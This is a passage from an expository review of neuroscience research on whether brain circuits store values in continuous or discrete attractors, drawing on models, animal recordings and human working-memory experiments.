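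Networks that were equally accurate over the 256 steps of their training could differ greatly in accuracy after that. In the long run, their average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points on the ring. A network can therefore behave like a continuous attractor during its task but turn out to be discrete when run for longer.

Some network designs come closer to an ideal continuous attractor. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), the activity of the whole population scales down each unit's response. In the trained networks, the maximum speed along the manifold was only about 0.0001 to 0.001 in the model's units, and almost all the fixed points on the manifold neither attracted nor repelled their neighbours.

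This is a good answer to the fine-tuning problem as long as the value is needed only for a limited time. It does not address diffusion, because Fenichel's theorem covers a fixed change in the connections, and ongoing noise still moves the state along a slow manifold as it would along a perfect one.

### More neurons, and help from outside

The simplest way to reduce diffusion is to add neurons, but halving the typical error takes four times as many. In the network modeled in *Slow diffusive dynamics in a chaotic balanced neural network*, each population had 100,000 neurons, and the stored value still moved by about 0.01 in one second, within a usable range of −0.2 to 0.2. Slower neurons and more regular firing would also reduce diffusion.

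Adding neurons works only if their errors are independent, and *Correlated Neural Variability in Persistent State Networks* (2012) points out that recordings from pairs of cortical neurons contradict this. If the errors of any two neurons in the averaging network have a correlation of 0.01, the variance per step cannot fall below 0.01σ², so even a million neurons do no better than 100 independent ones. Correlation matters less in a ring, because an error shared by all the neurons raises or lowers the whole bump of activity without moving it.

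The extra neurons must also represent the same range of values more finely. *Multiple bumps can enhance robustness to noise in continuous attractor networks* shows that if they extend the range instead, noisy input causes more diffusion in larger networks.

A larger population slows the error without correcting it, so it leaves the claim that correction needs discrete states untouched.

Sensory cues correct the error. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, help it keep track of its position. *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark* (Neuroscience News, 2015) summarises a study which found that the error in this estimate grows with time and distance, and that meeting a wall reduces it. In the ring of 1,000 neurons, an accurate cue every ten seconds would keep the typical error below about 6°, however long the task lasted.

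This correction involves nothing discrete, since both the cue and the stored value can be graded. The claim is therefore false as a general statement about error correction. But this kind of correction, like rereading a question, cannot restore an intermediate result that exists only in the drifting state.

### Chains of small wells

Another remedy is to make the attractor slightly less continuous. An integrator is a circuit that adds up its inputs over time, such as the one that holds the eyes in position after each movement. In *Model for a robust neural integrator*, Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues (2002) note that earlier models needed connections accurate to better than 1 per cent. Their model replaces the ordinary units with bistable ones, which can stay either on or off under the same input, and represents the value by the number of units on. A small error in the feedback does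 not switch a unit, so the value does not change. *Robust persistent neural activity in a model integrator with multiple hysteretic dendrites* (2003) puts several bistable compartments inside each neuron, which gives the circuit more levels.

The landscape is then a chain of small valleys instead of a level line. The valleys protect the value against both noise and imprecise connections, but they protect it less when they are closer together. If the valleys in the earlier ring were 10° apart instead of 30°, with equally steep sides, the barriers would be a third as high. The rounding error would fall to about 3°, but the average time to drift by 30° would drop from 46 hours to about 12 minutes.

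Wells also erase the effect of small inputs. If an input should turn the stored angle by 1°, the state moves slightly up the side of its well and slides back. Ten such inputs, spaced far apart in time, would leave the angle unchanged instead of turning it by 10°.

Koulakov and colleagues' remedy supports the claim about discrete states because its stability comes from them. It also shows that a value can be discrete in the circuit but look graded when measured too coarsely to reveal the steps.

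### One value spread over several modules

Grid cells are the most serious challenge to the claim. They form groups called modules, and each module's firing pattern repeats across space at its own spacing. A module stores only the animal's position within one repetition, so it takes a combination of modules to distinguish one repetition from another.

Suppose three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 metres. At 11 metres along a track, they hold the remainders 2, 3 and 1, and no other position in the first 60 metres gives the same three numbers. If diffusion changes them to 2.1, 2.9 and 1.0, they no longer match any position exactly. The closest match is still 11 metres, so a circuit that finds this match can reset all three modules. This corrects the error without outside information, even though each module holds a continuous value.

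This protection fails in two cases. First, if all three remainders increase by 0.1, they match a position of 11.1 metres perfectly. The valid combinations form a continuous line, and no decoder can detect an error along that line, just as in a single attractor. Second, a large error in one module can move the estimate far from the true position. If the first remainder slips from 2 to 1, the estimate jumps by 20 metres, from 11 to 31. The code can tolerate larger errors if some of its range goes unused. For example, using only the first 15 metres of the track doubles the largest error in a single module that the code can correct, from half a metre to one metre.

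Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) showed that a simple neural network could carry out this correction. Each readout cell stands for one location, and the cell whose location best matches the modules wins a competition and then resets the modules. In one simulation, an animal sat still for 36 seconds in a box three metres wide. Without correction, the location estimate from nine modules drifted by as much as 131 cm, compared with about 31 cm for a single conventional population. With correction, the readout was right every time.

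The correction also worked with imprecise connections. Sreenivasan and Fiete deleted 5 per cent of the connections between the modules and the readout cells, and varied the rest by about 2 per cent. After a simulated walk of nine metres, the median error was 34 cm, compared with about 78 metres for the conventional population.

The code's main drawback is the number of cells its readout needs. In another simulation, covering a range of 300 metres with one cell every 10 cm took 3,000 cells. For plausible numbers of neurons in a rat, Sreenivasan and Fiete estimated that the code reduced the error about a hundredfold compared with a conventional population, or 40- to 50-fold if that population received as many extra neurons as the readout used. The range of the code grows exponentially with the number of modules, but so does the number of readout cells needed to cover it, which cancels the exponential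 advantage. Readout cells 50 cm apart failed almost completely, because the modules had drifted too far by the time the animal reached the next cell's location.

More efficient codes may exist. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) proved that the resolution of nested modules can improve exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each neuron is unreliable. Koyluoglu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any code could achieve if it stored its parts in continuous attractors. Suppose the typical error in each network grows to about 71 per cent of the full range. Averaging five networks that hold the same value reduces the error to 32 per cent, while the theoretical minimum with coding is 1.6 per cent. With ten networks, the figures are 22 and 0.1 per cent. These minimums leave out the resources needed for encoding and decoding, and Koyluoglu and colleagues say it is unclear whether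 a brain could do either efficiently enough.

Grid codes therefore show that a system can correct some of its own errors without discrete states. Correction requires gaps between valid states, so that a small error produces a recognisably invalid state. A code with continuous parts can have gaps in every direction but one. Error in the remaining direction still diffuses, though more slowly, unless something rounds the state to a discrete value. Sreenivasan and Fiete's network does this, because the winning readout cell always represents one of a finite set of locations.

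Grid codes also end up working with discrete values when they carry out calculations. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) found that a network can compute for any length of time with arbitrarily small error if each neuron's noise stays below a threshold. One version, which combined a ten-module grid code with 3,000-fold repetition, tolerated the error rates of biological neurons. The protected operations were logic gates, whose inputs and outputs are either 0 or 1.

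## What recordings from animal brains show

In theory, a circuit of noisy neurons can hold a value in either discrete or continuous attractors. To find out which kind a real circuit has, neuroscientists record many of its neurons at once, and in the best experiments they also disturb them.

### Testing for an attractor

Activity that outlasts its input is only weak evidence for an attractor. Single neurons might stay active through slow processes inside the cell. The recorded region might also be copying a signal that another part of the brain maintains.

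Disturbing the neural activity helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a mouse is planning to lick to the right, and researchers measure its neural activity on a scale where +1 means a plan to lick right and −1 means a plan to lick left. They briefly push the activity toward −1 and watch where it goes afterward. The table assumes that the boundary between the two basins is at 0.

| Test | Discrete attractors at −1 and +1 | Continuous attractor from −1 to +1 | Copy of a signal from elsewhere |
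|---|---|---|---|
| Push from +1 to 0.4 | Returns to +1 | Stays near 0.4 | Returns to +1 |
| Push from +1 to −0.2 | Continues to −1 | Stays near −0.2 | Returns to +1 |
| Push in a direction unrelated to the scale | Returns to +1 | Returns to +1 | Returns to +1 |
| Differences between repeated trials | Stay small | Grow with time | Depend on the source |

After a small push, activity returns to +1 in both a discrete attractor and a copy, so convincing experiments push it far enough that it stays in a new place or settles in a different attractor. Even then, discrete attractors like the closely spaced wells and slowly drifting rings described earlier can look continuous if the recordings are too coarse or too short.

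### A planned movement in mice

The best evidence for discrete attractors comes from a study of short-term memory that Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019. As the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* explains, mice heard a sound that indicated whether to lick left or right, then had to wait briefly before licking. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal region involved in planning movements, stayed active in a pattern that matched the coming lick. An input normally affects a neuron's output for only about 20 milliseconds, so something had to sustain this activity.

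Inagaki and colleagues first checked whether single neurons alone were sustaining the activity during the wait. They recorded from inside the cells and injected small currents, but the cells did not respond more slowly during the wait or fire more bursts of spikes. The researchers then compared trials and found that activity became more alike across them as the wait went on, whereas diffusion along a continuous attractor would have had the opposite effect.

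The last test used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can control them with a laser. After a brief disturbance, the activity usually returned to the pattern for the planned lick. Occasionally it went to the opposite pattern, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

These mistakes are stronger evidence than the recoveries. If the region had only been copying a plan from elsewhere, it should have returned to the correct plan every time. The mistakes also left the mouse with a clear plan for the wrong lick, as an error in a digital relay would. The team's model network, which had two attractors, reproduced many of the observations.

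However, the task had only two correct answers, and any system that has to lick either left or right must end up in one of two states before it moves. The argument about reasoning requires that brains use discrete states because of noise, but the experiment shows only that the circuit corrects errors by returning to such states. The same mice might have formed a graded memory in a task with a graded answer.

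### Graded values in flies and mice

The fruit fly has a circuit that closely resembles the ring network from theory. Cells called E-PG neurons form a ring in the centre of its brain, and a single bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) watched this bump under a microscope while flies, with their heads held still, flew in front of a screen showing a scene that turned whenever the fly tried to turn. The researchers measured the bump in ten flies with a simple scene, a complex scene and no scene. The bump followed the fly's heading with either scene and persisted in darkness.

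The researchers then used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. As the new bump grew, the old one faded and disappeared. After they switched the laser off, the new bump settled at its natural strength and either stayed there for several seconds or slowly drifted. A continuous attractor should behave this way. The result also shows that the ring was not simply copying the heading from another circuit, because a copy would have moved back to the old position.

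In darkness, Kim and colleagues saw the bump drift gradually through neighbouring positions, as a diffusing value would. A set of competing discrete states could also allow only one bump at a time, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant position. Vivek Jayaraman, whose laboratory did the work, called the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

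The experiment was too short to establish that every heading is equally stable. The fly may not need a perfect ring, since it can correct its sense of heading by looking. When Kim and colleagues suddenly shifted the scene a short distance, the bump usually slid to the new position, but it was more likely to jump after a larger shift.

In mammals, the evidence for such a ring is less direct. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that neurons signaling head direction keep firing without input, and that their combined activity traces out a ring. But nobody has yet been able to measure how these neurons connect to each other.

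The best test of a continuous attractor in a mammal concerns aggression. In earlier recordings from male mice, activity in part of the hypothalamus moved along a line as a fight intensified and faded only slowly afterwards. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) let mice watch other mice fight, because a mouse cannot fight while its head is fixed under a microscope. Watching engages about 70 per cent of the same neurons as fighting.

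After removing the fighting mice, the researchers picked the five neurons that contributed most to the position along the line and stimulated them for two seconds at a time, with 20-second gaps. In eight mice, the first few pulses moved the activity of the wider population further along the line. The activity fell back a little during each gap but did not return to its starting level.

In seven mice, the researchers stimulated five other neurons, which pushed the activity off the line. The activity then returned to roughly the point where it had left the line. If the researchers had first moved the activity up the line, it returned to the new point, not the original one. The circuit therefore passed both tests for a continuous attractor, because it kept changes along the line and removed changes away from it.

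The attractor is leaky, however, and its range is short. Vinograd and colleagues measured time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so activity keeps between 67 and 90 per cent of its value over a 20-second gap. The activity also stopped rising after the third pulse. These limits may be acceptable for a mood, which should fade once the danger has passed, but a circuit that lost even a tenth of its value every 20 seconds would store a number poorly.

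The study also bears on the fine-tuning problem. In a network model, slow chemical signals lasting about 20 seconds could sustain activity for that long over a wide range of connection densities, while ordinary fast connections between neurons could not. How slowly the activity faded still depended on the connections between neurons. Differences in how strongly the relevant neurons influenced each other accounted for 87 per cent of the variation across the eight mice.

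In all three cases, the type of attractor fits the type of information. The plan to lick left or right is discrete, while heading and the intensity of aggression are continuous. This makes it unlikely that noise forces brains to use discrete states everywhere, and suggests that evolution or learning has produced the kind of stability each task requires.

### Steps or ramps in parietal cortex

To make a decision, the brain has to turn continuous evidence into one of a few discrete actions. Researchers have long disagreed about when this happens. Much of the dispute concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of macaques, a part of the parietal cortex where neurons are active while a monkey decides where to look.

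The average firing rate of these neurons rises or falls gradually while the monkey considers the evidence. The traditional explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, and the animal then chooses. In this model, the state is graded during the decision and becomes discrete only at the end.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that averaging over trials can make sudden jumps in a neuron's firing rate look like a gradual ramp. If a neuron jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second on every trial, at a random moment within the same one-second window, its average rate climbs smoothly. Halfway through the window, the neuron has jumped on about half of the trials, so the average is about 30. They fitted ramping and stepping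 models to spikes from single trials, and the stepping model described most of the neurons better.

In a *Comment* on the paper, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that this result depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that a stepping model explained other existing data less well. Latimer's team replied in a *Response to Comment* (2016) that these points did not affect their finding, which was only that stepping gave the better statistical description of the spikes.

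Zylberberg and Shadlen's *Cause for pause* (2016) pointed out that a firing rate cannot fall indefinitely, and that a downward ramp can resemble a step when it levels off at a floor. Using ramping models that included this floor, they argued that ramping explained about half of the neurons better. A later comparison, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, used a more realistic description of how neurons spike. Stepping was still the better fit for more of the neurons when compared with the original ramping model, but after extending the ramping model too, the study concluded that both kinds of dynamics underlie the responses.

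The two models are hard to tell apart because one neuron produces so few spikes. The neuron in the example fires about two spikes per tenth of a second before its jump and four after it, and chance alone typically changes these counts by 1.4 and 2. If a hundred such neurons with independent noise all jumped together, they would fire about 200 spikes before the jump and 400 after it, with chance variation of only 14 and 20, so the jump would be unmistakable on a single trial.

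In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from many LIP neurons simultaneously in macaques. On single trials, the neurons' combined activity behaved like the graded running total in the drift-diffusion model. A commentary on the study, *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (Talluri and Nienborg, 2024), treats this as further evidence that drift-diffusion underlies decisions. The recordings suggest that LIP as a whole carries a graded value while the monkey is making up its mind, though they don't rule out steps in individual neurons.

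Whether activity in LIP ramps or steps doesn't show whether LIP has attractors, because both patterns describe how activity moves when nobody disturbs it. Activity can ramp as a network gradually approaches a discrete attractor, or step because the network's input has suddenly changed.

### Committing to a choice

Two studies from 2025 estimated the whole landscape of a decision from neural recordings, instead of choosing between a step and a ramp in advance. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 12 rats heard randomly timed clicks from the left and right and received water if they turned to the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, with about 318 neurons per probe in each session. They then used a neural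 network to estimate how much of the change in activity came from the clicks and how much from the circuit's own dynamics.

At first, the clicks drove most of the change in neural activity. Later, the circuit's own dynamics drove most of it, and the activity changed direction and largely stopped responding to clicks. Luo and colleagues compared this result with three earlier attractor models, in which evidence moves the state along a line or a slow channel that is stable from the start. Across 27 sessions, a model restricted to these three possibilities fitted the recordings less well than the unrestricted model.

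The researchers suspected that the rat made up its mind at the turn. If so, later clicks should not affect the choice. Using a simpler model, they could identify this moment in 34.7 per cent of trials, and its timing varied widely. In the 9,397 trials with enough clicks on both sides of the moment, the influence of the clicks dropped abruptly to zero after it. Rats were also less accurate in trials where they found no such moment.

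The simpler model could explain why, during the same decision, activity ramps up in some neurons and steps in others. It gives each neuron one level of involvement while evidence accumulates and a separate level after the animal has committed. A neuron equally involved in both phases produces a ramp, and one involved mainly after commitment produces something like a step.

Like rounding, the rat's commitment stops small inputs from changing the result, which filters out noise but also good evidence. Luo and colleagues did not push the activity away from its path after commitment to see whether it would come back, so their results show when the circuit stops responding to its input, but not how well it corrects errors afterwards.

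Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, found a landscape that looks more like the textbook picture. Two macaques saw a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched a target of whichever colour was more common, as soon as they were ready. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare arm movements, and assumed that a single number x describes how far the decision has progressed towards one choice or the other. It changes according to

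dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t),

where Φ is the height of the landscape at x, D is the strength of the noise, and ξ is a random fluctuation. The first term makes x roll downhill, and the second pushes it around at random. Genkin and colleagues did not assume any particular shape for Φ but estimated it from the spikes, while letting each neuron respond to x in its own way.

In the 184 neurons for which the calculation worked, the landscape had the same basic shape. It sloped down almost evenly towards the correct choice and had a single barrier before the wrong one. When the colours were easier to distinguish, the slope was steeper and the barrier higher. Errors happened when noise carried the decision over the barrier. Using neurons recorded together, the model predicted one monkey's choices with a median accuracy of about 90 per cent and the other's with 73 per cent, compared with 50 per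 cent for guessing.

The team applied the same method to spikes from a simulated network with two discrete attractors and again found a landscape with a single barrier. This supports an attractor explanation, and neither a simple ramp nor a simple step would produce such a barrier. But the calculation ends each trial when x reaches a choice, so it describes how the activity gets there, not whether it would stay. The evidence for stability therefore comes from the resemblance to the simulation.

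The studies also differ in how many numbers they needed to describe a decision. Luo and colleagues generally needed two, and Genkin and colleagues only one. Their methods may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues modeled each neuron's activity as close to a weighted sum of the underlying numbers, whereas Genkin and colleagues allowed more complicated relationships. That flexibility can reduce how many numbers are needed, just as a position on a curved path takes two coordinates on a flat map but only one if you measure the distance along the path. The tasks also differed, since the rats had to wait for a fixed time and the monkeys could respond whenever they liked.

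*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) also reports a transition between deliberation and commitment in monkeys. It was one of the four strongest patterns in activity from the premotor, motor and prefrontal cortex and from the globus pallidus, a deeper structure involved in movement. Together, these studies suggest that the brain keeps a graded value while it collects evidence, without rounding it after every click, and makes it discrete when it has to select an action.

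### Tasks with several steps

Reasoning differs from these decisions because the result of one step becomes the input to the next. Only a few recordings come close to showing this.

LIP neurons represent a decision only if it is linked to a particular eye movement, so we would expect them to stop representing it when the eyes move for some other reason. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, So and Shadlen (2022) recorded many LIP neurons in two rhesus monkeys that had to move their eyes partway through a decision. The neurons active before the movement passed information about the unfinished decision to those active after it, and the decision continued.

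In the telephone comparison, this looks more like an analogue relay than a digital one, because the neurons were passing on a decision that the monkey was still making. But a few successful transfers cannot show whether a graded value would survive a hundred of them.

To study how the brain combines a remembered rule with new information, Muyuan Xu and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to keep a rule in mind and then choose between two options based on both the rule and a cue. According to a summary by IRCN, a neuroscience institute at the University of Tokyo, activity in the prefrontal cortex was probably in a stable state while the monkeys remembered the rule. The cue set off a burst of activity, but the prefrontal cortex began to combine the cue with the rule only 70 milliseconds after the burst started. Slow connections between neurons cannot explain this delay.

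Xu and colleagues suggest that the cortex uses this time to become less stable. A memory should resist small disturbances, but new information is also a disturbance, which is why small inputs had no lasting effect on the chain of small wells. A chain of reasoning would need a circuit that is stable while it stores a result and sensitive while it computes the next one.

To test the idea, the team trained an artificial network on a similar task. The network became unstable for a short time, during which it was sensitive to the input. The team calls the resulting structure a branching channel. The state returns to its path after a disturbance, except near the branching point, where a small input can send it down either branch. The researchers also suggest how several channels could connect to form a tree.

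This is a plausible way to build a long chain of discrete choices, with noise removed between branches. However, the evidence from the monkeys covers only one branch. The researchers observed the destabilisation in the artificial network and proposed it as an explanation for the delay in the brain, and the tree is also a proposal.

*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) reports the longest sequence. Two monkeys chose between two options over blocks of 80 trials. One option produced a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and these probabilities swapped once near the middle of each block. A single missing reward is weak evidence that the swap has happened, so the monkeys had to collect evidence over several trials. When a monkey has chosen the initially better option, a missing reward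 is 2.3 times as likely after the swap as before it, and three in a row are about 13 times as likely.

The data came from eight sessions with between 573 and 1,023 neurons each in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Kim, Chow and Averbeck looked for a pattern of activity that represented the probability of a swap, and found that a simple sum predicted its strength well:

activity on the next trial = activity on this trial + a shift that depends on the reward.

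A missing reward generally raised the activity, and a reward lowered it. At the start of each trial the activity was steady, as it would be at one position on a line attractor. It then moved away from that position while the monkey looked at an option and waited for the outcome, so a line attractor could not describe the whole trial.

The information survived this movement because the starting position determined the path. Trials that began with different estimates followed paths that stayed far enough apart to distinguish the estimates. A brain can therefore carry a graded value through several events while its activity changes.

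This doesn't solve the problem of accumulating errors, though. If the dynamics keep an estimate of 0.4 separate from one of 0.3, they will also preserve an error that turns 0.3 into 0.4. The task tolerates small errors, which would only make the monkey switch a little too early or too late. Each reward also provides new outside evidence, which mental arithmetic doesn't. The researchers disturbed the relevant activity only in artificial networks, and the journal *eLife* rated the study's evidence as incomplete.

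Recordings from more demanding tasks have long been rare. In *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making*, Balaguer-Ballester, Lapish and colleagues (2011) wrote that there was little direct evidence that activity converges on stable patterns, especially in higher areas of the cortex. They used a statistical method to look for such patterns in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, during a task that combined memory with decisions. Newer experiments have much better recordings, but those that test attractors most directly still use simple tasks.

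None of the animals in these studies had to draw a long chain of conclusions, each serving as a premise for the next. Kim, Chow and Averbeck's monkeys updated one running estimate, and Xu's combined one rule with one cue. An attractor in a two-choice task shows that a circuit can hold one of two plans, but not that reasoning relies on attractors. A direct test would have to disturb an intermediate result in a long chain and check whether the brain restored it, rounded it to the nearest valid value, or carried the error into the next step.

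## What behaviour shows about memory and chained thinking

So far, laboratory animals have done only short tasks. People can follow instructions to remember an exact shade of blue, or to add two to a number and compare the result with five. Their mistakes give indirect evidence about attractors, because different kinds of storage should lead to different errors. A diffusing memory is equally likely to drift in either direction, whereas discrete attractors would pull memories towards a few favoured values.

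### Memories that drift towards a few colours

Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues looked for this pull in memory for colours in *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory* (2019). Ninety people saw one or three coloured squares for a fifth of a second. After 1 or 7 seconds, they adjusted the colour of a new square to match the one they had seen in the same place. The colours came equally often from all around a colour circle. Two monkeys did a similar task with one or two colours and shorter delays, and answered by looking at a point on a colour wheel.

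Errors increased with the delay and with the number of colours. People and monkeys also reported some colours more often than they had seen them. When people saw a colour 10° away from one of these favourites, their average answer was about 4° closer to it. For the two monkeys, the shift was about 6° and 7°. These shifts rule out the simplest alternative, that participants who had forgotten the colour guessed a favourite, because such guesses would not depend on which colour they had seen.

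To separate the pull from random noise, the researchers described the remembered colour as an angle θ that changes according to

dθ = β G(θ) dt + σ dW,

where G(θ) gives the direction and relative speed of the drift at each colour, β is the strength of the drift, σ is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random step. The attractors are the colours towards which the drift points from both sides. The researchers estimated the shape of G from each participant's answers. They also let drift and noise have different strengths while the person was taking in the colour (encoding) and during the delay. If β is zero, only diffusion is left.

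The model with drift during both encoding and the delay fitted better than versions without it. Errors also grew more slowly for colours near an attractor than for colours between two attractors, as they should if the pull continues during the delay. But most of the pull seems to happen during encoding. In a further experiment with 120 people, removing drift during encoding lowered the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 7.25, while removing drift during the delay lowered it by only 0.04. Much of the movement towards favoured colours may therefore happen during perception, before noise builds up in memory.

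### Why a small bias can reduce the total error

An attractor makes the average answer less accurate, but it also makes answers vary less. The two effects combine as

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose someone remembers a colour 20° from an attractor, and noise spreads the memory with a standard deviation of 15°. If the attractor moves every memory a fifth of the way towards itself, the average answer is 4° off, but the standard deviation falls to 12°. The typical error is then √(4² + 12²), or about 12.6°, instead of 15°. After a shorter delay, when the noise has a standard deviation of only 5°, the same pull increases the typical error from 5° to about 5.7°.

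Panichello and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated their fitted model with and without attractors. For colours drawn evenly from the circle, attractors made memory less accurate at first and began to help only after about 17 seconds. People in the experiments never had to remember a colour for more than 7 seconds, so the attractors probably made their answers slightly worse on average.

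Outside the laboratory, some colours are more common than others. In the simulations, attractors reduced error at every delay if half the colours lay near an attractor. The researchers then tested whether people's attractors adapt to what they see. They showed another 120 people four groups of colours more often than the rest, with different groups for each person. Attractors tended to form at the common colours. Over the session, the pull towards them grew stronger in trials with a 4-second delay but not in those with a half-second delay, which suggests that learning changed memory rather than perception. Participants did not seem to notice that some colours were more common, since about half said they had seen some more often than others, the same share as in an experiment where all colours were equally common.

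These results suggest that the brain can learn from experience which values are worth rounding to.

Birds show a similar pattern. In *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli*, Apostel, Panichello and colleagues (2023) trained two jackdaws to peck the remembered colour on a wheel of 64. Over nearly 200,000 trials, one bird's answers drifted towards six colours and the other's towards seven, compared with four for people. The birds earned food only if they were within about 20° of the right colour, while the monkeys were rewarded for answers up to 60° off, so coarse categories would have lost the birds more rewards.

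Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years, so the similarity suggests that drift towards categories is widely useful. However, adding drift during the delay clearly improved the model for only one bird, while drift during encoding was enough for the other. The screen also showed some hues more brightly than others. This may have affected where the attractors lay, but it would not explain why the bias grew when the task demanded more of the birds' memory.

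### Does the pull keep up with the noise?

In Panichello and colleagues' fitted model, remembering three colours instead of one increased both the noise and the pull. This would be good evidence that brains use discrete states to correct for noise, since the correction would strengthen when it was most needed.

Penny (2024), in *Stochastic attractor models of visual working memory*, showed that behaviour alone cannot easily establish whether pull increases with the number of items. When Penny simulated answers in which only the noise increased, the fitted model showed an increase in both noise and pull. The ratio of pull to noise is easier to estimate. In Panichello and colleagues' results, it fell from 15.3 with one colour to 12.7 with three, so the pull weakened relative to the noise.

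Penny also tested a different kind of attractor, which changes on each trial to match the colours a person has to remember. If the colours are a particular red, green and blue, the landscape in the model has wells at exactly those three shades. If noise moves the memory of the red square into the green square's well, the person reports green, which psychologists call a swap error. Like a misread symbol on a digital line, the answer is a valid value but the wrong one.

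When Penny pooled the answers of all 90 people in the colour experiment, the model with fixed favourite colours was best. Among individuals, the model with wells at the remembered items was best for 65 and pure diffusion for 25. This doesn't rule out fixed favourites, because simulations showed that one person's 200 trials are too few to detect them reliably. In a separate experiment by Schneegans and Bays, ten people remembered the locations of coloured discs. The model with wells at the remembered items was best for each of them and for the pooled data.

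A well at the remembered value would protect it from diffusion without rounding it to one of a fixed set of values. But Penny's model doesn't include neurons, so it doesn't explain how a brain could create a new well within a fraction of a second.

### More information than the wells could hold

Changes in the connections between neurons could create such a well. Brennan and Proekt (2023) proposed this in *Attractor dynamics with activity-dependent plasticity capture human working memory across time scales* after finding that fixed attractors could not explain their data. They asked 161 people to remember the position of a dot on a line for up to 20 seconds, nearly three times the longest delay in the colour experiments.

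Answers gathered around two positions, as if the line had two wells, and the bias grew with the delay before levelling off. These results resembled those for colours, but a model with two fixed wells explained 88 per cent of the variation in the distribution of answers after 1 second and only 69 per cent after 20. The bias also developed about ten times as fast in the model as in the experiment.

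Another problem did not depend on the details of the fit. Suppose two dots, one fifth and two fifths of the way along the line, both belong to the left-hand well. Once the memories have settled, both answers come from the bottom of that well, so nobody can tell from an answer which dot the person saw. Two wells can preserve at most one bit, left or right, and n wells can preserve at most log₂ n bits.

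People's answers still contained more than one bit after the bias had levelled off. Storing that much would take about four wells, or two bits, but four wells would not produce the observed pattern of answers. Brennan and Proekt also fitted a three-well model to the growth of the bias alone. It matched how fast the bias grew but predicted the wrong distribution of answers.

The researchers fixed the two-well model by letting the memory change the landscape. The longer the memory stays at a position, the deeper the landscape becomes there, as a ball resting on soft ground makes a dent and stays in it. In the brain, this could happen if activity temporarily changed the strength of connections between neurons (activity-dependent plasticity). The dent slows the memory's slide towards the nearest fixed well, so two memories that started in different places can stay apart. With this change, the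 model explained about 94 per cent of the variation at both 1 and 20 seconds, and the bias grew at the right speed.

The new model has two more adjustable numbers than the old one, so a better fit is less surprising. But it also correctly predicted a result the researchers had not used to fit it. If a dent lasts into the next trial, it should attract the next memory when the new dot is nearby. People's answers showed this attraction, and it grew with the delay, as in the model. Apostel and colleagues' jackdaws also erred towards the previous trial's colour, by up to about 7° in one bird and 6° in the other.

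Brennan and Proekt then asked whether discrete attractors still protect against noise when plasticity can form an energy well around whatever is being remembered. Without plasticity, discrete attractors were more accurate than a continuous one at long delays, as theory predicts. With plasticity, the continuous attractor was always more accurate. Brennan and Proekt suggest that the brain may have discrete attractors to compress complex memories into manageable chunks, rather than to resist noise.

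This is a serious objection to the claim that brains use discrete states because of noise. It is weakened, however, by the researchers' decision to pool answers from all 161 people. If each person had about four wells in slightly different places, pooling might blur them into two peaks. Brennan and Proekt reply that the biases looked similar from person to person, but they did not fit the model to individuals.

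Plasticity also can't correct existing errors as rounding can, because the dent forms wherever the memory happens to be. It could keep an intermediate result from drifting between steps, but it would not remove errors that the steps introduce.

### Feeding one result into the next

Alan Turing described calculation as a series of elementary operations, each passing its result to the next. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied the shortest possible chain. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and decided whether the result was larger or smaller than five.

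Their brains carried out the two operations roughly in order, but with some overlap. The comparison started before the addition or subtraction had finished, so it first used the digit on the screen and then switched to the result. If the digit was 4 and the instruction was to add two, for example, the comparison started with 4, which is smaller than five, although the correct result, 6, is larger. In a digital relay, the second operation would start only after receiving the result of the first.

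Sackur and Dehaene also presented digits that people did not consciously see and had them choose an answer anyway. People could still do each operation on its own but could not chain the two. The researchers concluded that chaining depends on conscious control.

Another possible explanation is that an unseen digit leaves only a weak signal, which fades over two steps. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes and comes out right 60 per cent of the time. A chain of two steps is then right only 52 per cent of the time, including the cases where both steps are wrong and the mistakes cancel. That is hard to distinguish from guessing. Conscious perception might therefore matter because it strengthens the signal between steps. The experiment doesn't show whether it also removes errors.

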